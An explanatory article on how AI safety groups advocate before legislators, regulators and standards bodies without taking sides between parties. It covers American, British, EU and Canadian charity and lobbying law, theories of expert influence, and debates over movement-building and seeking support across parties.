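# Non-partisan advocacy on AI safety before legislators, regulators and standards bodies

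## What non-partisan means, in practice and in law

Advocacy on AI safety aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI by changing laws, regulations and technical standards. Much of it comes from non-profit organisations with this as their main policy aim (safety groups), most of which call themselves non-partisan. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American lobbying group, describes itself as "a nonpartisan advocacy organization". It says it brings lawmakers, business leaders, security experts and engineers together to build support for "bipartisan AI policy". It wants that policy to include American leadership in AI chip manufacturing, security for the computing power on which AI runs, and measures against malicious use.

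How a group with such a list can be non-partisan depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least four senses. In the narrowest sense, it means backing no party or candidate. Others use it to mean seeking support for the same position from members of several parties. Americans call this bipartisan and Canadians call it multipartisan, but cross-party is the clearer general term. Some people take it as a promise to report the evidence fairly, whichever position it supports. Others take it as a promise not to seek any particular policy outcome, just as a parliamentary library should not try to influence the laws its readers write.

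Advocacy means seeking a policy outcome, and a group can do that while keeping the promises about parties, working methods and evidence. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make developers of the most advanced models submit them for testing before release. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists it among recent bipartisan bills. A group could lobby for that bill all year and still endorse nobody at the next election, recruit equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, and publish every study it found on whether such tests work, including the discouraging ones.

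A group can also have one of the other properties without the rest. A group that endorses nobody may talk to only one party. A group with friends in every party may have won them by telling each a different story, and 80,000 Hours warns would-be advocates that they will dislike the work if "strategically tailoring" a message to people who do not share all their views would frustrate them. An advocate who talks to one senator about Chinese chip smuggling and to another about child safety may be telling the truth both times, but each senator hears only part of the case. Outsiders can check a list of endorsements or co-sponsors much more easily than they can check whether a group presents evidence fairly.

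Undisclosed funding makes a group's non-partisanship even harder to check. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, called itself a "nonpartisan research organization" and in the same sentence gave its purpose as reducing catastrophic risks through policy development and advocacy. It refused money from companies that design or build AI, to protect its independence. It disclosed seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a former founding engineer at Skype, but withheld the names of the individual donors who supplied most of its budget, to protect their privacy. Refusing company money removed one obvious source of bias, but outsiders could not check whether the main donors were another without knowing who they were.

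### Kinds of group, and where they work

Safety groups offer officials different things. A research institute offers studies, such as the technical research on making AI systems safe done by the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. A technical evaluator runs tests, as METR does when it measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. Advisers lend expertise on a particular decision. When OpenAI wanted to change from a non-profit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group of lawyers, worked to brief their offices on what was at stake. A lobbying group such as the Action Fund asks legislators for particular policies. A mass campaign mobilises large numbers of people. PauseAI, for example, organises volunteers to protest and write to their representatives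 in favour of halting development of the most powerful systems.

Few organisations fit only one of these descriptions. The lawyers who briefed the attorneys general also helped organise an open letter against OpenAI's plan, and ControlAI, a London-based group, briefs legislators privately and runs a public campaign. 80,000 Hours makes a looser distinction between "insider" work, which tries to influence policy from within established institutions, and "outsider" work, which tries to change the political climate around them. This distinction is useful because the law often treats the two differently, as with the American spending limits described below.

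Safety groups direct most of this effort at legislatures, regulators and standards bodies. A legislature can make, amend or repeal statutes, and it sets the budgets and powers of the agencies under it. A regulator applies those statutes and, within the powers the legislature gave it, can issue detailed rules or guidance, investigate companies and impose penalties. Standards bodies are often private organisations, such as ISO and IEC internationally or CEN and CENELEC in Europe. Their committees agree by consensus on technical specifications, such as how a company should document a product's risks. They cannot compel anyone to follow a standard, but it can acquire legal weight when a law refers to it.

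Access differs too. In a legislature, only members vote, and an advocate must persuade a member to move an amendment. An expert from a non-profit can sometimes join a standards committee through a national standards organisation and draft the text.

### The American rules

US tax law has shaped American AI safety groups more than any statute on AI has. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities, including most research institutes, and lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the charity may not take part in election campaigns. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out both restrictions in detail.

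The government once came close to requiring that charities advocate no change at all. In 1919 the Treasury decided that organisations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, so their donors lost the tax deduction. Courts disagreed about what that phrase meant, and some denied the deduction to donors of any group that advocated change of any kind. In 1934 Congress instead limited how much charities could lobby. Senator Lyndon Johnson added the ban on campaigning from the Senate floor in 1954. Chung notes that Johnson compared the ban with the 1934 rule but misunderstood that rule. He thought it denied exemption to every group that lobbied, when it applied only to those that lobbied substantially.

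The IRS, the US tax authority, defines lobbying more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Its definition covers contacting legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, urging the public to do so, and advocating for or against legislation. But it does not count the acts of executive, judicial and administrative bodies as legislation. A charity that spends a year arguing with a federal agency over the wording of a rule has therefore done no lobbying for tax purposes. Alliance for Justice's *Administrative advocacy*, a guide for non-profits, concludes that charities may do as much of this work as they like. The same reasoning seems to cover work with standards committees, which don't pass legislation either.

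Testimony at the official request of a legislature generally falls outside the definition too, Chung writes, and so may "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". In the Treasury regulation behind that last exception, "nonpartisan" refers to fairness about evidence rather than to political parties. An analysis may take a position and still qualify if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. For elections, the IRS uses the word to mean neither favouring nor opposing a candidate. Its *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* allows a charity to hold public forums, publish voter guides and register voters "in a non-partisan manner". An official statement for or against a candidate breaks the ban on campaign intervention, as does a voter guide with evidence of bias. Neither use of the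 word in American tax law requires an organization to have no aim.

By default, the IRS decides whether a charity's lobbying is substantial by looking at all the facts of the case, including the hours of paid staff and volunteers as well as the money spent. The outcome is hard to predict, and a charity can lose its exemption over a single year of excessive lobbying. Since 1976 most charities, though not churches or private foundations, have been able to file a one-page form to choose a test that counts only spending. Chung cites an estimate from 2012 that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities had done so.

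According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a research institute with 501(c)(3) status that has sent in the form may spend on lobbying a percentage of what it spends on its charitable purposes, and that percentage falls as the budget grows. The rates Chung gives for grassroots lobbying, the legal term for appeals to the public, are a quarter of the general rates.

| Part of the $2 million | Rate, all lobbying | Allowance | Rate, appeals to the public | Allowance |
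|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | 1.25% | $6,250 |
| Total | | $250,000 | | $62,500 |

The $62,500 allowance for appeals to the public is part of the $250,000 total. If the institute spends all of it on advertisements that ask voters to ring their senators, it has $187,500 left for meeting senators itself. If it spends $300,000 on lobbying in all, it owes a 25 per cent tax on the $50,000 excess, or $12,500. It puts its exemption at risk only if, judged over a four-year period, it normally spends more than 150 per cent of either allowance, which at this size means $375,000 in all or $93,750 on appeals to the public. A law-firm paper from Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same scale and the same one-quarter limit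 on public appeals.

The scale favours an insider strategy, since a charity may spend its whole lobbying allowance on talking to legislators but only a quarter of it on mobilising the public. The share of its budget that a charity may spend on lobbying also falls as the budget grows. The institute in the example may spend 12.5 per cent, but one with a budget of $17 million may spend just under 6 per cent, because it has reached the $1 million ceiling, which does not rise with further growth.

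A group that finds this too restrictive can organise under section 501(c)(4) as a social welfare organisation. Its donors generally get no deduction, but according to the IRS it may make lobbying its primary activity, provided the legislation relates to its purposes. It may also do some election work, provided that is not its primary activity. The threshold for "primary" is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* raises the question of how to measure campaign activity, and adds that a group that mainly benefits private partisan interests may jeopardise its status.

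The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so the tax code would let it endorse candidates. It calls itself non-partisan because of its own policy, whereas the research institute in the worked example is legally required to be non-partisan.

Groups that want elections to be their main business can form a super PAC, a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may spend the money on independent efforts to elect or defeat candidates, but may not give any of it to candidates or co-ordinate its messages with them. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year. Super PACs date from 2010, after two court rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that although a super PAC must report its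 donors, the original source of the money may stay hidden when a donor is itself an organisation.

A super PAC that buys an advertisement telling people how to vote has backed a candidate, so it cannot be non-partisan in the narrow sense. It can at most be cross-party, by supporting candidates from both parties, as the Public First network does through separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

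Apart from tax law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations to register and report their federal lobbying once they pass certain thresholds. It counts contacts with senior executive officials about rules and policies as lobbying. A safety group's meeting with such an official can therefore be lobbying under the disclosure law but not under the tax code.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

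The British rules depend first on a charity's purpose, whereas the American rules depend first on how much lobbying it does. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022), which applies in England and Wales, states that no charity may have a political purpose, including changing the law. A charity may still campaign for a change in the law as a means to a charitable end. It may even put all its resources into the campaign for a period, provided that the campaign does not become the charity's reason for existing.

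In the guidance's examples, the Commission would refuse to register a body set up to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental charity that opposed government policy on airports as part of its wider work. For constitutional reasons, neither the Commission nor the courts can rule on whether a change in the law would benefit the public, so they cannot certify that a body is charitable if its only aim is to change the law. By this reasoning, a group founded solely to win a legal ban on superintelligence could not become a charity. A charity for public education about science could perhaps argue for the same ban, if it could show that doing so served its educational purpose.

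In England, political activity includes any attempt to change the policy or decisions of a public body, and the Commission's list of public bodies includes government agencies, the European Union and the United Nations. A charity that presses a regulator for stricter guidance on AI is therefore engaging in political activity, though the same work would not count as lobbying in America. Private companies are not on the list, so a British charity could put pressure on AI companies without engaging in political activity, for example by publishing an index that scores their safety practices, as the American safety group Future of Life Institute does. Private standards bodies also seem to fall outside the definition.

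The Commission asks more of charities in their dealings with parties than American tax law does. A charity must not support a party or a candidate, and it must also keep its dealings with parties balanced. The Commission would be concerned if a charity consistently enlisted politicians from only one party, and it suggests that a charity that comments on one party's draft manifesto should offer to do the same for the others. An English charity therefore has to be cross-party to some degree, as well as non-partisan. Under the guidance, campaign material may be emotive or controversial, but it must be accurate and have a legitimate evidence base.

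Elections bring in a separate body of law, which applies to charities and non-charities alike. Under the Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums*, a charity that has followed all the guidance on campaigning may still have to register with the Electoral Commission as a "non-party campaigner" if its material could appear to tell the public which parties or candidates support or oppose its policies. Since the Elections Act 2022, the threshold for registration has been £10,000 of such spending across the United Kingdom during the regulated period, which for a general election covers the year before polling day. The Charity Commission issues reminders at election time, most recently in *Charities and campaigning* (2026), before the Welsh and local elections in May. The British statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior officials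 for paying clients, so a safety group that speaks for itself need not join it.

The European Union has no charity law. A group in Brussels gets its legal form and any tax privileges from a member state, and national law governs its conduct in elections. The Union does require disclosure. A 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission requires organisations that try to influence EU policy to join the Transparency Register before they can do certain things, such as meet a commissioner or hold a long-term pass to the Parliament. Registrants must accept a code of conduct and list the laws they are trying to influence. Non-profits that represent no commercial interest must also publish their budget and main sources of funding, with the names of large contributors. The register does not limit the amount of lobbying or require neutrality, but its disclosure rules would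 have made it difficult for the Center for AI Policy to stay silent about its larger donors in Brussels.

Canada has moved furthest from limiting how much advocacy a charity may do. Until 2018 a charity could generally devote about a tenth of its resources to non-partisan political activity, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's answers to questions about the reform. Under the agency's *Public policy dialogue and development activities by charities* (2019), it may now devote all its resources to influencing laws and policies, if the work furthers the charitable purpose in its governing documents. As in English law, those documents cannot name influencing the law as a purpose.

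The Canadian ban on supporting or opposing parties and candidates is strict and extends to motive. If a charity's board minutes record a decision to work against a candidate, a campaign in that candidate's district breaks the rule even if it never mentions the candidate. A charity may publish all parties' positions on AI but may not put green ticks beside those it likes. It may show how every member of Parliament voted on a bill but may not single anyone out. The English guidance is more relaxed on this point and lets a charity tell the public how an individual member voted in order to change that member's mind.

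The tax agency also does not treat a charity's work as partisan just because a party adopts or attacks the charity's proposal, which is likely to matter more as parties take positions on AI. Canadian election law is stricter. During an election period, paid advertising that takes a position on an issue associated with a party or candidate can count as election advertising, and a group that spends $500 on it must register. An advertisement about AI that was ordinary public education last year can therefore become a regulated election expense if a party leader has since made a speech on the issue.

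### Why one organisation becomes two or three

Under US law, no single legal form does everything a safety group might want. A 501(c)(3) can receive tax-deductible gifts and do unlimited work with agencies and standards committees. A 501(c)(4) can lobby Congress without limit, and a super PAC can spend unlimited amounts supporting or opposing candidates. Many organisations therefore set up two or all three. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, for example, are the usual pairing of a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4). In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities, partly because the challenger could use this arrangement.

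It helps to set up the second body early, because a charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4). The two bodies must also keep their money separate. Chung notes that a charity's grant to an organisation that lobbies may itself count as lobbying. Because charities are banned from campaigning, a charity cannot pay for any of a sister organisation's election work. A 501(c)(4) may give money to a charity, and it may also give to a super PAC.

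The Charity Commission also lets a charity in England work alongside an associated campaigning body that is not a charity. In Scotland, *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance*, from the regulator OSCR, says that a charity in a joint campaign must make sure that a non-charitable partner's links with parties or candidates do not compromise the charity's independence. Canadian charities have less reason to set up a separate body, since they can spend all their resources on policy work and need one only to support parties and candidates.

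Keeping separate accounts does not give these organizations separate reputations. A legislator who receives a briefing from the charity, a request from the lobbying arm and an advertisement from the super PAC may well know that the same donors fund all three, although only the charity is legally required to stay out of the election.

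## The case for acting as technical experts

A safety group can avoid sharing a reputation with a super PAC by not having one, and some people think it should go further and offer officials only technical expertise. Officials who must write rules for advanced AI rarely have the time or training to judge what a test of a model measures, or whether a developer could comply with a draft clause. If a group answers such questions quickly and correctly, officials will start consulting it before they draft, when the rules are still easy to change. The group needs no members and little money to do this. But it keeps this access only while officials believe its answers, and they have reason to doubt its advice if they have just seen it protesting outside their building.

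### Help for legislators who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds. The idea that lobbyists buy votes also fits the evidence badly. In one analysis the paper cites, American farm groups raised their campaign contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill. And vote-buying doesn't explain why congressional offices give time to public interest groups that have neither money nor voters to offer.

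Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators run short of time. A senator may care about AI, crop prices and health insurance, but progress on any of them takes work, and her staff have only so many hours. Each hour spent on AI is an hour lost elsewhere, so she divides the time according to her priorities. Persuasion would change those priorities. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists usually leave them alone and instead increase how much she can get done, by supplying policy analysis, intelligence about what other legislators will do, and labour.

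The form of the help affects how much effort a legislator puts into AI. If a group writes a speech the senator was going to give anyway, it saves her office a day, and she may spend most of that day on other issues, such as crop prices. If the group brings her an idea for an amendment, she can use it only by assigning her own staff to work out the details and find supporters. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, which grows with what the recipient puts in. It draws her effort towards AI, possibly away from an issue lower on her list. A lobbyist should therefore help the allies who care most about the issue, and among those the ones best placed to get something done, such as committee chairs.

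Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will give access to like-minded public interest groups that cannot help them win re-election, which is encouraging for a safety group without a voter base. They also cite research in which such groups saw their reputation for accuracy as an advantage. In a later paper, Hall and Miler apply the same reasoning to regulators, arguing that lobbyists who object to an agency's decision help sympathetic legislators intervene in it.

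The theory gives less support to the claim that campaigning destroys trust. In Hall and Deardorff's account, the senator trusts the lobbyist because the group's testimony, reports and press releases show her that they want the same thing. A public position helps her find such a group. Hall and Deardorff warn that lying can ruin a lobbyist, but a group can campaign without lying. They also accept that grassroots pressure can make an opponent less active or tip an undecided legislator, and a free policy analysis is unlikely to do either. Companies can supply experts too. Business already dominates federal lobbying, and Hall and Deardorff worry that such help skews what legislators work on towards whoever can afford to provide it, even if no legislator does anything corrupt.

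### When officials do not know what they want

Unlike Hall and Deardorff's senator, officials who face a new technology may not know their goal, and experts can then influence the goal itself. Haas (1992) calls a network of professionals who do this an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

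Experts gain influence when officials are uncertain, often after a crisis. Officials can't tell which policy would serve their country, or even their own careers, so they ask specialists what causes what. The answers make some options look unworkable before anyone votes on them. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes standard there. Haas's journal issue includes a case on the protection of the ozone layer and another in which Emanuel Adler (1992) traces the ideas of American arms-control experts into negotiations with the Soviet Union and then into the limits on anti-missile systems. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research since then has been limited to groups of scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to know how often such experts fail.

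In 2023, politicians knew that they did not understand AI, so the people who explained it to them could add their own recommendations. Anton Leicht gives the example of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, a February 2025 post in his newsletter on AI politics. Sunak met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, and Leicht credits those meetings with the founding of the UK's AI Safety Institute and the first AI Safety Summit. Leicht argues that by 2025 politicians thought they did understand AI, and a quick search would show them which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, a bitterly contested Californian AI safety bill.

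Safety groups probably never formed an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He distinguishes such communities from interest groups partly by whether their knowledge base is disputed. But AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which safety groups exist to reduce, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. A safety group could move closer to his standard by announcing which findings would make it drop a proposal.

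Even a real consensus among experts may not influence policy much. Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to share the blame if it fails, though he thinks experts invited for these reasons may still shift policy in a different direction. He also cites a study of the post-war economic settlement, in which experts could agree only on matters far from political conflict. And opponents can find their own experts. One of Leicht's readers replied by quoting a history of the campaign to ban nuclear tests. Scientists had relied on their expertise to make their case, and when equally qualified scientists contradicted them, both the ban and their reputation for objectivity suffered.

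### Advocate or honest broker

Roger Pielke, who studies scientists' role in politics, sorts experts by how they affect the range of choices. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to his book *The Honest Broker*, he explains that a pure scientist, if one exists, stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome. An honest broker clarifies or adds to the options and leaves the choice to someone else, much as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go.

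In a chapter of *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke calls open advocacy a noble role in any democracy. But he objects to stealth issue advocates, who push for an outcome while posing as pure scientists or arbiters.

By these definitions, a safety group is an issue advocate most of the time. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book, puts think tanks and environmental activists in the same class. But a group can truthfully take on another role for a particular job. METR acts as a science arbiter if it only reports a measurement that a regulator asked for. A group with a view on dangerous models could still act as an honest broker if it set out licensing, compulsory testing, liability and doing nothing, with the drawbacks of each, and presented the options it disliked fairly. Pielke thinks individuals rarely manage this in a heated debate and that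 committees with official standing do it better. A group that lobbies for one bill and calls itself an honest broker on the same subject is a stealth advocate, even if its data is good.

*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, revives the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who admits that particular values and interests guide the analysis but uses it to help solve a common problem instead of narrowing the choice. "Thoughtful partisan" is a more honest description than "neutral" for a group that has a declared aim and does careful research.

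### Two experts and one threshold

Advocacy is especially hard to spot when it takes the form of a number. Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, advise a regulator on whether a company may release a new model, and they agree on all the facts. Each year, the model will save five lives by improving medical diagnosis, but it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Ana calculates an expected loss of 0.1 lives a year (1/10,000 × 1,000), which is less than the five saved, so she recommends release. Ben believes that nobody may expose the public to more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of mass death without its consent, whatever the benefits. The model's risk is 100 times his limit, so he recommends refusal.

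Better testing might not get Ana and Ben to agree. If a new study lowered the estimated risk to 1 in 100,000, Ana would still say yes, and Ben would still say no because the risk would be ten times his limit. They disagree about whether benefits to some people can justify a small chance of catastrophe for others, which no test of the model can settle.

If Ben tells the regulator that science requires a limit of one in a million, he is a stealth advocate. Ana is one too if she presents her sum as the only rational method. Either could instead report the probability, how sure they are of it, and which models each possible limit would keep off the market. They could also recommend a limit, provided they said which values it rested on.

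Deciding what to measure involves values too. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen fears that an agenda of technical audits and evaluations will create a bureaucracy that supports companies' endless data collection instead of questioning it.

### A consensus organised by NeurIPS

If committees make better honest brokers than single groups, AI researchers could set one up. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a research conference that drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024, to organise scientific consensus on AI policy. Researchers and companies already produce evidence, and he thinks the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, summarises it well. But he sees no process for helping scientists reach agreements they do not yet have.

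His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and balance. The authors reach agreement through debate rather than voting. Where they disagree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

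Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with cheap pilots: a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. He suggests that these could address which evaluations to use and what thresholds should decide which models a law covers. President Biden's executive order on AI set one such threshold at 10^26 operations during training, and researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a good enough proxy for danger.

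He expects colleagues to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who differ about the dangers can still agree that better measurement is needed. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry funding, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage that problem.

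Safety groups have a particular reason for caution. Bommasani acknowledges criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement favours expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones. A similar process for AI could leave out the catastrophic risks that these groups most want officials to hear about. Nor would it remove value judgements. Bommasani himself says that the burden a rule should impose goes beyond science. Pielke has even accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

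### The argument against a mass movement

Leicht doubts that neutral expertise still works, but he is even more worried by the mass movement that many in the field were turning to instead. He argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that such a movement would drift away from its founders' aims. Arguments about losing control of AI have not caught on as a political platform, so organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies.

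The movement's demands would also have to change as the technology did. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he says, its central demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Without such a measure, leaders would struggle to explain a change of course, and supporters with more popular causes could take over the movement.

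Expert groups would then be blamed for the movement's mistakes. Few people outside the field can tell its organisations apart, and protests attract more attention than technical reports. Opponents could point to shared funders and to shared staff, since MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had begun steering people into movement-building. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radical activists can help moderates, but says this works only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He thinks common funding makes that very unlikely. He also fears that organised support would look manufactured. He writes that senior officials in the Trump administration already dismissed much of the advice they could link to the field's major funders.

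He does not name any of those officials or give a case in which an expert group lost access because of a protest. His closest example is the damage to the field's reputation from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur. That shows guilt by association happens, but a donor's fraud is very different from a rowdy demonstration.

Leicht recommends narrow organisations that can credibly speak for a particular constituency, rather than a movement. He praises Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress through legislation on child sexual abuse material. Others think this is too little. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges advocates to go to town halls, unions and churches.

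Leicht's own February post supports their case. He wrote that voters approve of AI safety rules when pollsters ask but rank other issues far higher, and that neither American party had adopted the cause. Experts could still get a measure through Congress quietly, with votes from both parties, but only if supporting it carried little political risk. Once the risk is high, one party has a reason to attack the measure in public, and a good technical memo gives the other no reason to defend it.

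## The case for seeking support in every party

A law on advanced AI has to pass and then survive elections. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes, which neither party usually has alone. A British or Canadian government with a majority can pass a bill without the opposition, but the opposition can repeal it after winning power. A safety law that lasted only two years would miss most of the models its supporters worry about, because nobody has built them yet. An advocate who expects one party to attack a bill can also recruit defenders in both parties beforehand.

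Executive orders are quicker to make and undo than legislation. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he returned to office, and Leicht predicted in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025) that the next Democratic president would undo Trump's own AI orders too.

Nobody can be sure which party will be in power when an accident makes legislators want to act fast. The Center for AI Policy drafted a model bill largely so that Congress would have a text ready in such a crisis. If the text already has named supporters in both parties, either party can take it up without seeming to adopt the other's idea.

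### Co-sponsors first

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the now-closed Center for AI Policy, drew a rule from this reasoning that advocates should insist on co-sponsors from both parties for every bill they endorse. Co-sponsors have backed a bill publicly, so they would have to explain a change of mind, unlike a senator who only signaled support in a private meeting. Green-Lowe thinks advocates broke this rule when they pushed for Biden's executive order, because executive orders have no co-sponsors. He says advocates have to accept it when legislators refuse a proposal, because trying to go around them will backfire.

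He also recommends that a group hire from both parties, so that someone in the office can say how a draft sounds to a Republican, and that it check open letters for insults to either party before signing. At work, staff from places like Berkeley, where he says 90 per cent voted for Kamala Harris, should stop comparing AI to global warming and COVID. He estimates this takes about four hours of training per person.

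The co-sponsor rule is easy to satisfy, because one Republican who already distrusts technology companies can make a bill bipartisan without persuading any of his colleagues. A stricter rule might require a co-sponsor who sits on the relevant committee or has influence with the party's leaders. But the stricter the rule, the more easily one party can block an advocate from supporting a bill. If that party's leaders oppose all regulation, an advocate who follows the rule has no bill to support.

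Some people on the left think safety advocates should join them, since the left already distrusts AI companies. Others in the field reply that much of the left thinks AI is overhyped, which makes it harder to campaign there on AI's dangers. Republicans also hold the White House until January 2029, and many advocates expect very powerful systems before then.

### From research to lobbying

Winning co-sponsors in both parties takes a lot of meetings, and Green-Lowe thinks too few people are paid to hold them. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and called the ratio backwards. In his view, the core problem is that executives who release a model early keep much of the profit and bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. Changing those incentives takes political effort as well as research that describes them. He also sees no reason to wait for better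 policies, because audits, insurance requirements and whistleblower protections would improve on having almost no rules.

He supports this with a rough calculation. He estimates that his group's model bill would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion.

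The calculation shows that a law could be worth far more than it costs, if one accepts the guess of 0.1 per cent. It doesn't show what one more lobbyist is worth, which depends on how much that lobbyist improves the law's odds of passing. Green-Lowe argues that extra money can only help a campaign, but opponents can spend more in response, and AI companies have more to spend. He also had a stake in the answer, as the head of an advocacy group that needed donations. And lobbyists need researchers to produce the policy analysis that Hall and Deardorff describe.

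### Only one cause

A group can lose a hard-won ally over an issue unrelated to AI. In 2026 a writer in the field argued that AI safety advocates should not take up a second cause, and imagined an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people start to wonder how worried she is about the asteroid. Advocates should therefore fight the political battles that AI safety requires, such as those over licensing and treaties, and keep quiet in public about immigration, housing and the Middle East.

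The writer cites climate change as a warning. Campaigners appealed to everyone's children and the whole planet, but the issue still split Americans by party. The writer blames fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades branding it as left-wing, and activists who seemed to confirm this by taking up other left-wing causes. One reader called this too simple and pointed out that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action.

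The line between AI safety and a second cause is also hard to draw. Some advocates think AI would do its worst damage by concentrating power in a few hands, so they see competition law as part of AI safety. Job losses are similarly hard to classify. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A group that talks about jobs to reach more voters should be able to explain what its bill would do for workers.

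### Messengers and messages

AE Studio, a technology company that researches alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend), spent the months before the 2024 election pitching the subject to Republican lawmakers. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the company's own account, appeared after Trump won. It argues that keeping AI from disempowering humanity is a conservative project because conservatives want to preserve the institutions and values they inherited. It also argues that an AI that escaped American control would threaten the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would, and that if safer systems also turn out to be more useful, funding safety research strengthens America's lead.

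AE Studio's staff began with how little researchers understand about what happens inside a model, moved on to security holes at the leading companies and Chinese theft of their work, and left policy until last. By their account, officials started proposing measures themselves, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute. When lawmakers asked how to solve the problem, the staff suggested a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, focused on neglected approaches to alignment. The staff acknowledge in a footnote that AE Studio works on such approaches and had at first hesitated to lobby for them.

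This pitch changed the request as well as the reasons for it. AE Studio told Republicans that alignment did not require slowing progress, and it preferred research funding to restrictive rules. AE Studio can make this pitch honestly if it believes it, but a group that wants compulsory testing could not. AE Studio itself reported the pitch's success, and its reports describe conversations rather than votes.

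AE Studio also warns others not to fake political allegiance and asks for more "genuine conservatives" to carry the message. In its survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work), fewer than 2 per cent identified as conservative.

The founder of the Alliance for Secure AI, Brendan Steinhauser, was a credible Republican. He was a Texas consultant who, according to Texas Standard, had run Senator John Cornyn's successful re-election campaign. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes the six-figure advertising campaign that the Alliance launched around Washington in June 2025, with one advertisement for the right and one for the left. The advertisement on Fox News and Newsmax showed Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity.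 Musk put them at about 20 per cent, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, then warned that tech workers would lose their jobs. In the advertisement on MSNBC and CNN, the journalist Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talked about AI's effect on employment.

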